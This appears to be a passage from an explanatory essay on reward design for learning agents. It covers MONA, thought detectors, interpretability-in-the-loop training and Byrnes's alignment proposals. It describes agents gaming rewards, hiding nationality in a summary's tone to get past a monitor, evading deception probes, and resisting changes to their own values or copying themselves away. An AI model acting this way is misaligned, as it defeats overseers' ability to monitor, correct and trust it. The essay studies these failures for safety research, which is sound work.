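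Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without discussing it. Programs with a written reward function rarely use a discount factor (γ) below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that projects with human trainers had used 0.7 for a chat-room agent, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. One prosthetic-arm controller used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted only 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

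Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained agents at various values of γ, using reward models learned from 19 people's feedback. With γ at 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, meaning they never reached the top within 400 steps. With γ at 0.99, 18 did. The agents that failed collected more predicted human reward than those that succeeded, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in circles. However, the 19 people had trained an agent with γ at 0, and might have given different feedback to one that gave weight to future reward.

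A second experiment removed this doubt by letting people train the agent at the same γ it would be tested with. The agent had to cross a 30-square maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Forty-two people recruited online each trained it at one of five values of γ, until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working and adjusted, and at γ of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward. Half of the people who mostly punished still created such a loop.

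A short horizon stops the circling, but it limits what the trainer can teach. The owner has to judge every step, and the robot learns a routine without learning its purpose. Knox and Stone therefore tried keeping the long horizon and changing what happens at the goal. In their continuing version of the maze, an agent that reached the goal returned to the start, so finishing no longer ended its reward. In the kitchen example, a robot that can begin another mug after each success earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 34 for circling.

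With 107 trainers, agents now did about equally well at every γ below 1, but those with a higher γ had learned more. Knox and Stone tested the 19 agents that people had successfully trained at 0.99 by starting each one from ten different squares off the usual route, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. With the usual route blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. This is decent evidence that a long horizon lets a person teach a goal and not just a path, although the maze was small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move.

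Learning a reward model from comparisons involves a similar but hidden choice. The designer can't observe how a person comparing two clips of behaviour weighs early events against late ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) speculatively suggests that the algorithm should use the same discounting as the person, both when it infers the rewards and when it trains the policy. But psychologists and economists have firmly established that people don't usually discount by a fixed proportion per step, so no single γ is likely to match.

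### Leaving the foresight to the overseer

Knox and Stone wanted the agent to consider rewards further into the future so that it could surpass its trainer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the agent's horizon for safety. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more steps to earn a reward that no single step would earn. For example, an agent might disable a check and then do what the check would have caught. People can't edit the reward to forbid such a plan if no one understands it.

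In MONA, each act earns

r = r_I + r_A

and the agent maximises this sum for the current step only, as if γ were 0. Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the act improves the prospects for later. The agent can therefore still make preparations that take many steps to pay off, but it learns to make them because the overseer thinks they look useful. Its own later success never reaches back to strengthen them.

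Van Roy's agent got stuck because its designer had mixed value into the reward, which the agent then summed over many steps. MONA also mixes value into the reward, but its agent doesn't sum that reward over steps. TAMER has the same structure as MONA, with the trainer supplying the foresight. MONA adds the rule that the overseer must not base approval on what the action actually led to.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small test environments, using identical rewards for both.

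In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by bad code that passed them. The MONA model scored lower on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to show much effect.)

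In the second, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English" and nothing else, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without it.

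In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

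The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1, every step cost 0.01, and the attempt ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and this trick took 30, they would earn 0.9 and 1.7. Agents with a long horizon learned the trick, and the MONA agent didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and added errors to the approval. With more errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was a horizon long enough to learn the task but too short to learn the trick.

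A further test by Farquhar and colleagues shows why the rule about outcomes matters. They replaced the overseer's opinion of each loan summary with the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. Although the model was still trained one step at a time, it again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Even a well-informed forecast can cause this problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, but their prediction wouldn't show that the signal was unwanted.

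MONA conflicts directly with Byrnes's one-year wait and with Silver and Sutton's call for rewards based on consequences. Waiting a year lets the trainer see what happened. MONA gives up that information because an agent rewarded for results can learn to make them look good. Neither approach is safer in general. Outcomes are the better guide when a trainer can measure them and the agent can't tamper with the measurement, as in chess. An overseer's approval is better when the agent can influence how its results look and the overseer can judge a single step.

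MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that contains the expected answer to each test, or an answer that flatters the user. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer. The designer also has to make each step small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a highly capable agent. MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step plots, but a model that has picked up long-term goals some other way could still pursue them.

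MONA also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because closer monitoring seemed enough for the systems of the time. They presented it as preparation for later systems. Byrnes is more sceptical of short horizons in general, because he thinks an agent that doesn't care how the world turns out would be too ineffective to count as a general agent.

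### How often to respond

Poole and Lee (2021) point out in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that frequent feedback makes learning easier, because a person's response soon after an action makes it clearer which action is being judged than a written reward function that gives a reward only at the end. But approval at every step requires many human judgments, which are expensive to collect, and this is one reason designers use reward models.

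Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind used an intermediate amount of feedback in 2022. Their agents, which had learned the basics by imitation, followed people's instructions in a simulated 3D world. Raters reviewed recordings and marked where the agent made progress on the person's request and where it made a mistake. A reward model then learned from comparisons between points in the same recording. If a rater marked progress when the agent picked up the right toy, the model learned to score the situation afterwards above the situation before, and for a mistake it learned the reverse. Raters didn't have to judge every step or give numerical scores, but their marks still gave the learner more detail than a single judgment of the whole recording would. Reinforcement learning on these rewards improved the agents, including in live sessions with people. Developers of language-model agents have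 since used similar methods, such as the Qwen team's labels on stretches of a coding session.

Trainers can save effort by giving plenty of feedback early and less later, but under the plain temporal-difference rule this slowly undoes the lesson, just as the owner's absence in the garden did. If the robot values loading the dishwasher at 1 and the owner now presses the button after only one success in ten, the value drops to 0.41 on average after ten more successes (with α at 0.1) and eventually settles near 0.1.

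The designer can tell the algorithm which attempts the owner watched and have it skip the rest, so that an unwatched success counts as missing information and not as a zero. A reward model can also give feedback in the owner's place, but it goes out of date. TAMER gives more weight to recent feedback because trainers' standards seem to change. Ye and Benton's stories show a second reason for regular updates, because the writer learned to exploit a grader that had stopped receiving expert comments. Byrnes's planning agent copes best with rare presses of the reward button, because it can predict which actions will earn one.

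Heavy praise at the start can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. Knox and Stone repeated their continuing maze experiment at γ = 0.99 with an agent that mostly updated the values of squares near its current position, as agents must in problems too large to recalculate everywhere. This agent took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original agent. The researchers suspect that early praise raised the values of squares around the start while distant squares stayed at 0, so the agent kept returning to where it had already been. The trainer could not praise the agent near the goal until it got there.

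### Whether the shaping ever stops

Training on feedback can also stop. Developers of language models usually release a model with fixed weights and apply what they learn from users to the next version, while OpenClaw-RL keeps training a personal agent as people use it. Byrnes argued in 2025 that, with a future general agent, both continuing and stopping this training would be dangerous.

He has in mind an agent whose world-model and value function learn separately. Telling the robot that the neighbours have moved changes its world-model but not its values, while a reward changes its values. The designer could set α to 0 in the value function and let the world-model keep learning, as it must for a general agent to be useful. The agent might lose some ability, depending on how much it relies on trained habits instead of planning.

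If the values never stop changing, they fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores how tidy a living room is through a camera by the door, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for pushing the toys behind the sofa. The value of hiding toys rises from 0 to 0.1, and reaches 0.65 after ten such successes. If the robot started out preferring a tidy room, training gradually replaces that preference with one for a room that looks tidy from the door.

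Freezing the values early would prevent this, but they would then have to apply to situations that arise later. For example, a visiting child might build a tent out of blankets when the robot has never learned whether a tent is a mess or a game. A person could think it over and notice how she feels about it, but the robot has only the associations that "tidy" had when its training stopped. Byrnes expects these associations to give strange results as the agent learns more and the world changes. He grants that language models already apply words like "flourishing" sensibly to odd science-fiction cases, but points out that their training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Some researchers expect an agent with frozen values to cause a catastrophe, while others expect a gradual drift or a merely disappointing future. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes but admits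 that he has no crisp argument for this.

The result would also depend on what the agent learned first. In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early often helps because a program picks up the simple, true pattern before memorising noise. Byrnes doubts that the desires people want the agent to have are the simple ones. "Don't mislead the owner" and "don't get caught misleading the owner" both require the robot to keep track of what she believes, and she gets annoyed only when she catches it. The robot could well learn the wrong rule first, in which case stopping early would not help.

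The designer may not be the one who makes this decision. An agent that plans for the future has a reason to protect its current desires, just as someone who has campaigned for nuclear disarmament for years would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. The agent could avoid experiences that would change it, or alter its own learning rate. That would be welcome if its desires were good, but a serious problem if the trainer still wanted to correct them. Byrnes regards such resistance as a strong default but not a certainty, since people often approve in hindsight of how their own desires changed.

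He offers no solution, but he thinks it matters which updates stop and in which situations. In his account, encounters with people who are physically present shape human compassion, which then stays largely fixed when they are absent, so most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends. A designer could crudely imitate this by letting the camera's scores change the robot's values only while the owner is there to check behind the sofa. The robot would then learn nothing from tricks it played while she was out, but it would still learn from any trick that fooled her while she watched.

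## Rewarding internal states picked out by words

A robot rewarded only on the image from a camera by the door may get the same reward for pushing toys behind the sofa as for putting them in their box. But its world-model predicts different locations for the toys in each case, so a reward function with access to those predictions could score the two acts differently, even if the camera images were identical.

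Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's acts and their outward results, not on what the agent is thinking. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he writes that this covers almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models. A reward model that scores a finished answer is behaviourist. So is the owner's button, even if the trainer waits a year before pressing it, because the trainer still sees only results.

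A non-behaviourist reward also depends on the agent's internal state:

R(s, a, h)

Here h stands for the agent's activations, the numbers that the units of its networks take on while it considers a thought. These numbers come without labels, so a programmer who wants to reward thoughts about human flourishing first has to find the activations that represent it. Byrnes has described three designs that use words or people to find the right ones:

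| Design | How developers find the activations | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Concept edit | They record what is active when the agent hears "human flourishing" | One change to its value function |
| Thought detector | People label videos, and a detector learns from the labels | A reward for each thought, depending on how strongly it activates the detector |
| Approval reward | They build the agent to recognise people and model their feelings | A reward whenever it believes that someone approves of it |

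The concept edit sets a value directly, so strictly speaking it is not a reward. An edit can change a value from 0 to 10 in one step. With α at 0.1, a reward of 10 would raise that value only to 1, and approaching 10 would take many more such rewards.

### Loving the moon

Byrnes introduces the concept edit in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) by asking readers to imagine that the person they most admire announces that the moon is awesome, and that this makes them devoted fans of the moon. They would gaze at it, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards, and volunteer if NASA wanted astronauts for a trip there. They would do these things because the concept of the moon, and therefore plans that contain it, had become more attractive to them, even though nobody had rewarded the acts themselves.

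Byrnes explains this with a simplified model of the brain, in which one part (roughly the cortex) produces thoughts and another (roughly the basal ganglia) rates them. The rating is the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad the value function judges it to be. A thought combines several concepts, and its valence is approximately a weighted average of theirs:

valence of a thought = Σ wᵢvᵢ

In this formula, vᵢ is the valence of concept i and wᵢ is that concept's share of the thought. Suppose the moon has a valence of 10, a poster on a wall 0, and a white circle on a black background 1. If a thought about a moon poster consists of these three in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its valence is 5 + 0 + 0.2 = 5.2. The shares depend on what the person is attending to, so the same poster can seem more or less appealing from moment to moment.

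It is odd to call the moon good or bad, because it is neither a plan that someone can carry out nor a state of the world that someone can bring about. Byrnes agrees that a smart person would notice this but doubts that it would make much difference. If someone insists that people ought to put pebbles in their ears, a listener can keep asking why, but the answers eventually have to reach something that simply seems good or bad to the listener. The same is true when a person decides alone what to do with their life. If the moon has a high enough valence, their reasoning will tend to end with the moon.

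The weighted average is incomplete. The thought "a supervillain blows up the moon" contains the moon, so the formula gives it a positive valence, though a fan of the moon would hate the idea. Byrnes suggests that the brain handles this thought in two steps, with the moon first present and then absent, and that the drop in value makes it unpleasant. In the example, a drop from 10 to 0 would count as −10. He loosely compares this to the temporal-difference rule but omits the details, which he is still unsure about. Those details matter a good deal for the plan, because "help people flourish" and "stop people flourishing" contain nearly the same concepts.

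### Editing one concept

For the same edit in an AI system, Byrnes assumes a planning agent that has already learned a lot of human language. It must have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase. The developers show it videos and record which units activate when someone says "human flourishing". They then check when else those units are active and what they connect to. Once satisfied, they give the concept a very high valence, and perhaps set every other valence to zero.

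The developers have to make the edit after the agent has formed the concept but before it might be able to hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes that the concept appears long before the agent is willing and able to resist. Isolating the agent might lengthen this interval, as might having it learn at first only by watching.

The developers would also have to protect the new value from ordinary learning. Under the temporal-difference rule, if the agent thinks about flourishing, receives no reward and moves on to a thought worth 0, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The concept's valence drops to 9 and keeps falling each time this happens. Byrnes's plan avoids this because the edit is the only outside intervention in the agent's desires, and no reward function revises them afterwards.

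Byrnes uses "human flourishing" only as an example of a target. He prefers it to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, because he can't tell whether a given scenario fits that description. A reader suggested increasing the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes thinks this combines several concepts, whereas the edit needs a single concept that the agent already uses as a unit.

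Byrnes reports no test of the 2023 plan, which requires a kind of agent that nobody has built. One commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* argues that current models may find concepts like human flourishing relatively easy to learn, even from text alone, but notes the lack of experiments near human level. If so, that would support the plan's assumption that the concept exists, but not its prediction about what the agent does after the edit.

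Byrnes saw no strong reason to believe either that the plan would work or that it would fail. By success he meant a future much better than the present, not the best possible one. He was still more optimistic than researchers who expect a powerful AI to end up with an essentially random goal. In July 2026, he wrote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he had no great plan for controlling such an agent's motivations, and he had more hope for designs based on human social instincts.

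### The words and the thing

When someone in a video says "human flourishing", the agent's concept of flourishing is active, but so are its concepts of a person speaking those words and of a video on a screen. Suppose careless developers give each concept a valence in proportion to its activity in the recordings. Speakers often mention flourishing in passing, so the concept itself gets 4, while the spoken words get 10 and the video gets 6. The agent then compares two plans:

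| Concept | Valence | Share of "play a video of someone saying the words" | Share of "help a neighbour recover from surgery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Someone saying "human flourishing" | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A video on a screen | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cooking and driving | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Valence of the plan** | | **8.2** | **3.2** |

The agent plays the video. If the developers had instead given flourishing a valence of 10 and everything else 0, the video would score 1 and helping the neighbour would score 8.

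A small mistake might do little harm in this example. If the spoken words kept a valence of 3, the video would score only 2.8. But an agent that considers many plans may find one that consists almost entirely of the words, such as filling the house with loudspeakers. That plan scores about as much as the words themselves, so their valence has to stay below 8, the score for helping the neighbour.

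Byrnes accepts that the plan could fail in this way. He would address this with the extra work on the candidate concept before the edit, which depends on interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a network represents. He adds that the agent must come to believe that the real world is real and videos are not. This might require some training with a robot body, which would be slower and more expensive than training on videos alone.

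### Valuing what one cannot perceive

Another objection is that the agent could convince itself that people are flourishing everywhere, or that "human flourishing" is another name for hydrogen. Byrnes replies that the agent would have to plan to change its beliefs, and that it rates plans by its current values. A person who loves the moon would not choose to believe that the moon is a paper disc taped to the ceiling, because this plan does nothing for the moon. Likewise, the agent's world-model would predict a future in which the agent believes that people are flourishing but they are not.

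A commenter answered that people fail at this all the time. Someone who can perceive the moon only as a white circle overhead will protect a white circle, so the paper disc would satisfy them. The commenter compared this to bodybuilders who inject oil into their arms to imitate muscle, and to people who say they value peace in their social group but only avoid arguments. Under stress, people may also go back to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

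Byrnes objected that people can obviously value things they can't see, even creatures so far away that no signal from them will ever arrive. The commenter then clarified that a person needs some way of representing the moon to care about it. On this view, someone who thinks the moon is a piece of paper cares about the paper, whatever they call it, and someone who can't distinguish a happy smile from a pained one will in practice care about upturned lips.

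The disagreement on this narrower point is mostly about whether experience would later refine the agent's crude concept. People with a crude idea of something good often refine it this way. For example, a child who eats nothing but sweets feels sick and starts to want other food. Byrnes attributes this to the brain's innate reward function, which changes the child's values after the bad experience. His edited agent has no such function, so bad experiences would not correct a crude concept. The commenter also pointed out that the agent would judge a proposed correction by its current values. If it counts a paper disc as a moon, it would see giving up the disc for a distant rock that is much harder to protect as a bad deal.

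The argument that the agent would not distort a good concept to deceive itself also implies that it would not improve a bad one, so the developers would have to get the agent's concept right before the edit.

### Finding sincere helpfulness

Byrnes thinks the concept "I am being helpful and accepting correction" is much harder to find than "human flourishing", though it seems a natural choice for high valence because a correction may be impossible later. Developers would need to record the agent's activations while it was being sincerely helpful. But an agent that was only pretending, to avoid being switched off, would behave the same way, so the developers might give high valence to the activations for pretending instead.

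Videos of other people don't solve the problem. Suppose the agent watches Alice deceive Bob, and the developers give the active concept a strongly negative valence. They want an agent that dislikes deceiving people, but they may get one that dislikes anyone deceiving anyone. Such an agent could have a reason to take control of people to stop them from lying. Byrnes would welcome an agent with the first dislike and would want an agent with the second shut down.

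He calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it. Developers might find how the world-model represents the agent itself and connect that representation to the concept they learned from videos. Human social instincts seem to do something similar, since a teenager who sees all her friends wearing green lipstick may start to want to wear it herself. Developers could instead let the agent act and label what it does. That could be dangerous. People can also only label the lies they discover, so the agent might again learn only to avoid getting caught.

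### Useful habits and changing concepts

Setting every other valence to zero would leave a robot that cares only about human flourishing with no direct reason to recharge its battery. It could still work out that charging leads to flourishing, and the combined thought would have positive valence. Byrnes doubts that a real agent could work out every routine step this way. He suggests letting the agent learn positive values for useful steps after the edit, while its old values fade.

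But then the agent values its useful habits too, and nothing in the algorithm marks flourishing as the real goal and charging as a means. The agent might reflect on what it cares about and choose the habits over flourishing. Byrnes hopes that flourishing stays ahead, because a means acquires somewhat less value than the end it serves. The gap could be small. With γ at 0.9, a step immediately before something worth 10 settles at 9, and the step before that at 8.1. The same rule provides a partial safeguard by lowering a habit's value when the habit stops leading to anything valuable. With α at 0.1, ten useless repetitions would lower the 9 to 3.1.

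The concept of human flourishing may also fail as the agent learns more, like the robot's frozen idea of "tidy". Suppose the agent recognises flourishing by health, friendship, achievement and laughter, each scored from 0 to 1, and the highest score it can achieve for real people is 0.7 on each. The characters in a computer game have no bodies and score 0 for health, but they could score 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.75, so the agent would prefer the game. Byrnes imagines roughly this case, in which an agent wipes out humanity in favour of one endless, modified game of *The Sims* because the game is the best available match for flourishing, though not a good one. Another agent might stop people from ever changing, since "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for "human flourishing".

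His reply in 2023 was to hope for the best. The developers would have no control over how the agent interpreted the concept in its new understanding of the world.

### A reward for every thought

A thought detector would be used to reward the agent's thoughts after training. While the agent watches videos, people mark each second that shows a good example of human flourishing or in which someone says "human flourishing". The detector learns to predict these marks from the agent's activations. Once deployed, the agent receives a reward for each thought in proportion to how strongly that thought activates the detector. Byrnes calls this a lousy method with more than zero chance of working, provided that someone solved a number of other problems first.

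An agent could have many detectors. Some would concern safety, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" or "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone", and others would concern the task, such as "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". Byrnes also suggests a detector for every word in the dictionary, about 30,000. The word detectors would not affect the reward and would only help the programmers see what the agent was thinking about.

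Adding the safety and task scores would be risky. Suppose an honest plan scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and 1 for the solar panel, and a dishonest plan scores 0.9, 0.1 and 3. The dishonest plan has the higher total, 4.0 to 2.7. Byrnes proposes giving each score strongly diminishing returns or a minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 for honesty, the agent would reject the dishonest plan no matter how good its solar panel was.

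Several detectors might also show when the agent's concepts are breaking down. Possible signs Byrnes lists are that a detector becomes very uncertain, that detectors which used to agree start to disagree, or that the agent's rating of a plan swings between good and bad as it attends to different aspects. The agent could then treat any doubtful plan as bad and do nothing. Byrnes thinks this paralysis is acceptable in an early system, as long as the system isn't doing a job where inaction is dangerous, such as flying an aeroplane. But if the agent were always paralysed, its developers would probably reduce its caution until it did something useful, and he sees no guarantee that the remaining caution would be enough.

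An agent rewarded for its thoughts can also get reward by imagining a task instead of doing it. Suppose a vivid image of a spotless kitchen activates the detector at 0.9 and scrubbing a pan activates it at 0.4. The agent then gets 9 for ten steps of daydreaming and 4 for ten steps of scrubbing, so it can get more reward without cleaning anything. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward what the agent believes about the real kitchen, not what it imagines. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about an agent meant to care about others. He writes that what matters is pointing the reward function at the right thing, such as the agent's belief that those others are happy.

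### Training against a detector

Researchers could apply the same idea to today's language models by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and using its output as part of the reward. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* uses "interpretability-in-the-loop training" to mean any method that feeds an interpretability system's output into the reward or the training loss. Byrnes thinks the method deserves its very bad reputation, but he defends it under certain conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' safety plans, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the method "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025.

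For example, suppose a model has only two internal units. The first has a value of 2 whenever the model plans to deceive the user, and the probe reads only that unit and subtracts its value from the reward. Training can remove the penalty by making the model stop planning to deceive, or by moving the information about the plan to the second unit, where the rest of the model can still use it. Both changes raise the reward by 2, so training will make whichever one is easier to reach.

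One possible remedy is to stop the reward from changing the part of the model that the detector reads. In Byrnes's planning agent, reward changes the value function but not the world-model, so rewarding honest thoughts would not directly change the agent's concept of honesty. A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* asks whether developers would have to build this separation into a language model from the start, or could add it later by blocking some training updates. They also ask whether training would then produce a more roundabout way to defeat the detector.

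The robot could make a bad plan score well by shifting its attention. Suppose "tidy room" has a valence of 6 and "misleading the owner" has −10. If the robot gives the two equal shares of attention when it thinks about pushing toys behind the sofa, the plan scores 3 − 5 = −2. If it attends mostly to the tidiness, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the plan scores 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. The concepts haven't changed and the detector still recognises both, but the robot has learned to pay less attention to the one that lowers the score.

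Some researchers consider the strong taboo against using model internals in training a mistake. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, written after people criticised the interpretability company Goodfire for investing in this research, calls it a fairly normal topic in AI safety. The post's author, members of the Anthropic Fellows programme and the research organisation FAR have all worked on it. The post takes no position on whether developers of the most capable models should use such methods, but argues that they could plausibly help a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out.

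A critic replied to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that research was not the issue. The objection was to helping leading AI companies train on model internals for money, if that was really Goodfire's plan. Developers need interpretability tools as a "held-out test set for alignment", meaning a check that training has never had the chance to defeat. (The post's author said they would be surprised if Goodfire had such a plan.)

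In any experiment that trains a model against a deception probe, a lower deception score means little without an independent check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 90 of them. After training against the probe, it catches 9. The model may now make only 10 deceptive plans, with the probe still catching nine out of ten, or it may still make 100, with the probe now missing 91. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so researchers need a check that played no part in the training, such as a different kind of probe or test cases in which they already know whether the model is lying.

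### Approval as an internal reward

Byrnes argues that the human brain already contains a non-behaviourist reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines his model of the brain, in which a learning subsystem acquires knowledge during life and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies goals and rewards. He claims that one of these rewards is "Approval Reward", which is positive when another person seems pleased and negative when they seem displeased. It is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other.

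The reward depends on what the person believes Zoe is feeling, so it can also occur when she is absent and the person only imagines her reaction. Byrnes thinks this happens perhaps thousands of times a day and explains why most people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. If the robot had a similar reward and was alone with the toys, pushing them behind the sofa would earn 1 from the camera, but imagining the owner's reaction might subtract 2, for a total of −1. A button that the owner presses when she notices good behaviour can't have this effect while she is out.

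Agents trained by reinforcement learning won't have an approval reward unless programmers write one, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write one. Language models behave somewhat similarly because they imitate people, though researchers disagree about whether this behaviour would last in more capable models.

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes writes that a reward function for internal states requires the agent to have concepts for human emotions, with labels that the function can read. The agent could use emotions of its own to model other people's, or it could form the concepts by watching a lot of video, and programmers could then find and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because most of the difficulty lies in how an emotion relates to faces, voices and situations.

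The agent must also use these concepts when it meets people. Existing software can detect human faces and speech, and a small reward for paying attention to people could be enough to make the agent do this. Finally, the agent needs live conversations in which people react to what it does. Watching videos could teach it to care how others feel, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, but nobody in a video is judging the agent. The developers could choose whose approval counts by using a program that recognises those people.

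Byrnes spends much of the notes on how the result could go wrong. The agent might care about too few beings and treat humans as people treat bacteria, or about too many and spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy by itself could lead it to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, since this would make them feel good. Approval should work against that, because people would object, but sympathy could still prevail if the agent gradually changed what people object to. Byrnes argues that sympathy does nothing if it is very weak and overwhelms everything else if it is very strong, so some strength in between should work, though he doesn't know what it is.

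The desire for approval might also keep people honest only because they could be caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out, but a far more capable agent might be certain that nobody would. But he also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right, even if they will think less of him. He concludes that he cares more about being an honest person than about the risk of discovery. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom no one can manipulate into approving. He thinks this kind of pride could survive a large difference in power, but only if the agent acquires it in the right way.

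Byrnes's notes describe two ways a person can come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire others who share his taste. Byrnes distrusts the first way for AI. An agent that wants one person's approval will get it whenever it appears honest, and appearing honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. To bring about the second, he suggests making the agent strongly dislike being confused and delight in understanding things. It might then come to admire people who are clear and honest, and take pride in being like them.

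Byrnes compares this arrangement to a Rube Goldberg machine, and he is still working out how the liking turns into pride. If it depended on the agent wrongly assuming that other people share its tastes, a smart agent would soon correct the mistake and might lose the pride too. He now suspects that the brain mixes thoughts about oneself with thoughts about others in a way that needs no false belief, so the pride would be more likely to last.

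## What the trained agent comes to want

Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make an agent proud of being honest, but it is easy to build a button that a person can press to reward it. Suppose a robot's owner promises to press her button once the kitchen is clean. The robot cleans, she shows her approval and presses the button, and the learning algorithm receives a 1. Afterwards the robot might want clean kitchens, the owner's approval, the button press, or the number itself. As long as all four occur together, nobody can tell from its behaviour which one it wants. If the owner goes on holiday and leaves the button on a shelf, the robot may be able to press it without cleaning the kitchen or earning her approval, and what it does then could help show which it wants.

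### Which event gets the value

The temporal-difference rule partly explains what the trained agent comes to want. Suppose an episode consists of a promise, the finished work, a visible press and then a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 1, and every value starts at 0. The agent updates each event's value when the next event arrives.

| After round | Promise | Finished work | Visible press |
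|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the third round, the robot goes from finished work worth 0.25 to a press worth 0.75. The rule raises the value of the finished work by half the difference, to 0.5.

If the owner presses where the robot can't see her, the reward directly follows the work. After three rounds, the work is worth 0.875 and the promise 0.5. If the robot instead sees her smile and then press each time, after three rounds the smile is worth 0.5, the work 0.125 and the promise still nothing.

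If the owner presses after every finished job, the press gains value sooner than the work, but all the values eventually approach 1. The press keeps a higher value than the work only if she sometimes doesn't press. If she presses after half of the jobs, the work is worth about 0.5 on average, while the press stays near 1 because a reward always follows it.

The reward signal is a number that the algorithm uses to change the values. It has no column because the robot never observes it. The signal itself could gain value only if the robot had a concept of it and that concept were active just before rewards arrived.

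### Byrnes's case for the button

In *Reward button alignment*, from May 2025, Byrnes argues that developers could use this effect to make a planning agent want the press. His argument needs four premises:

1. The press is salient. The agent sees it, perhaps on a video feed, and already knows enough about the world to recognise it.
2. A reward reliably follows the press at once, and the agent has experienced this a few times. Telling it about the button is not enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing about them.
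3. Nothing else competes. Developers make other rewards, such as one for curiosity, much weaker than the button or switch them off. They can also set all earlier values to zero.
4. The trainer has kept his promises, so the agent's world-model predicts that doing the task will lead to a press.

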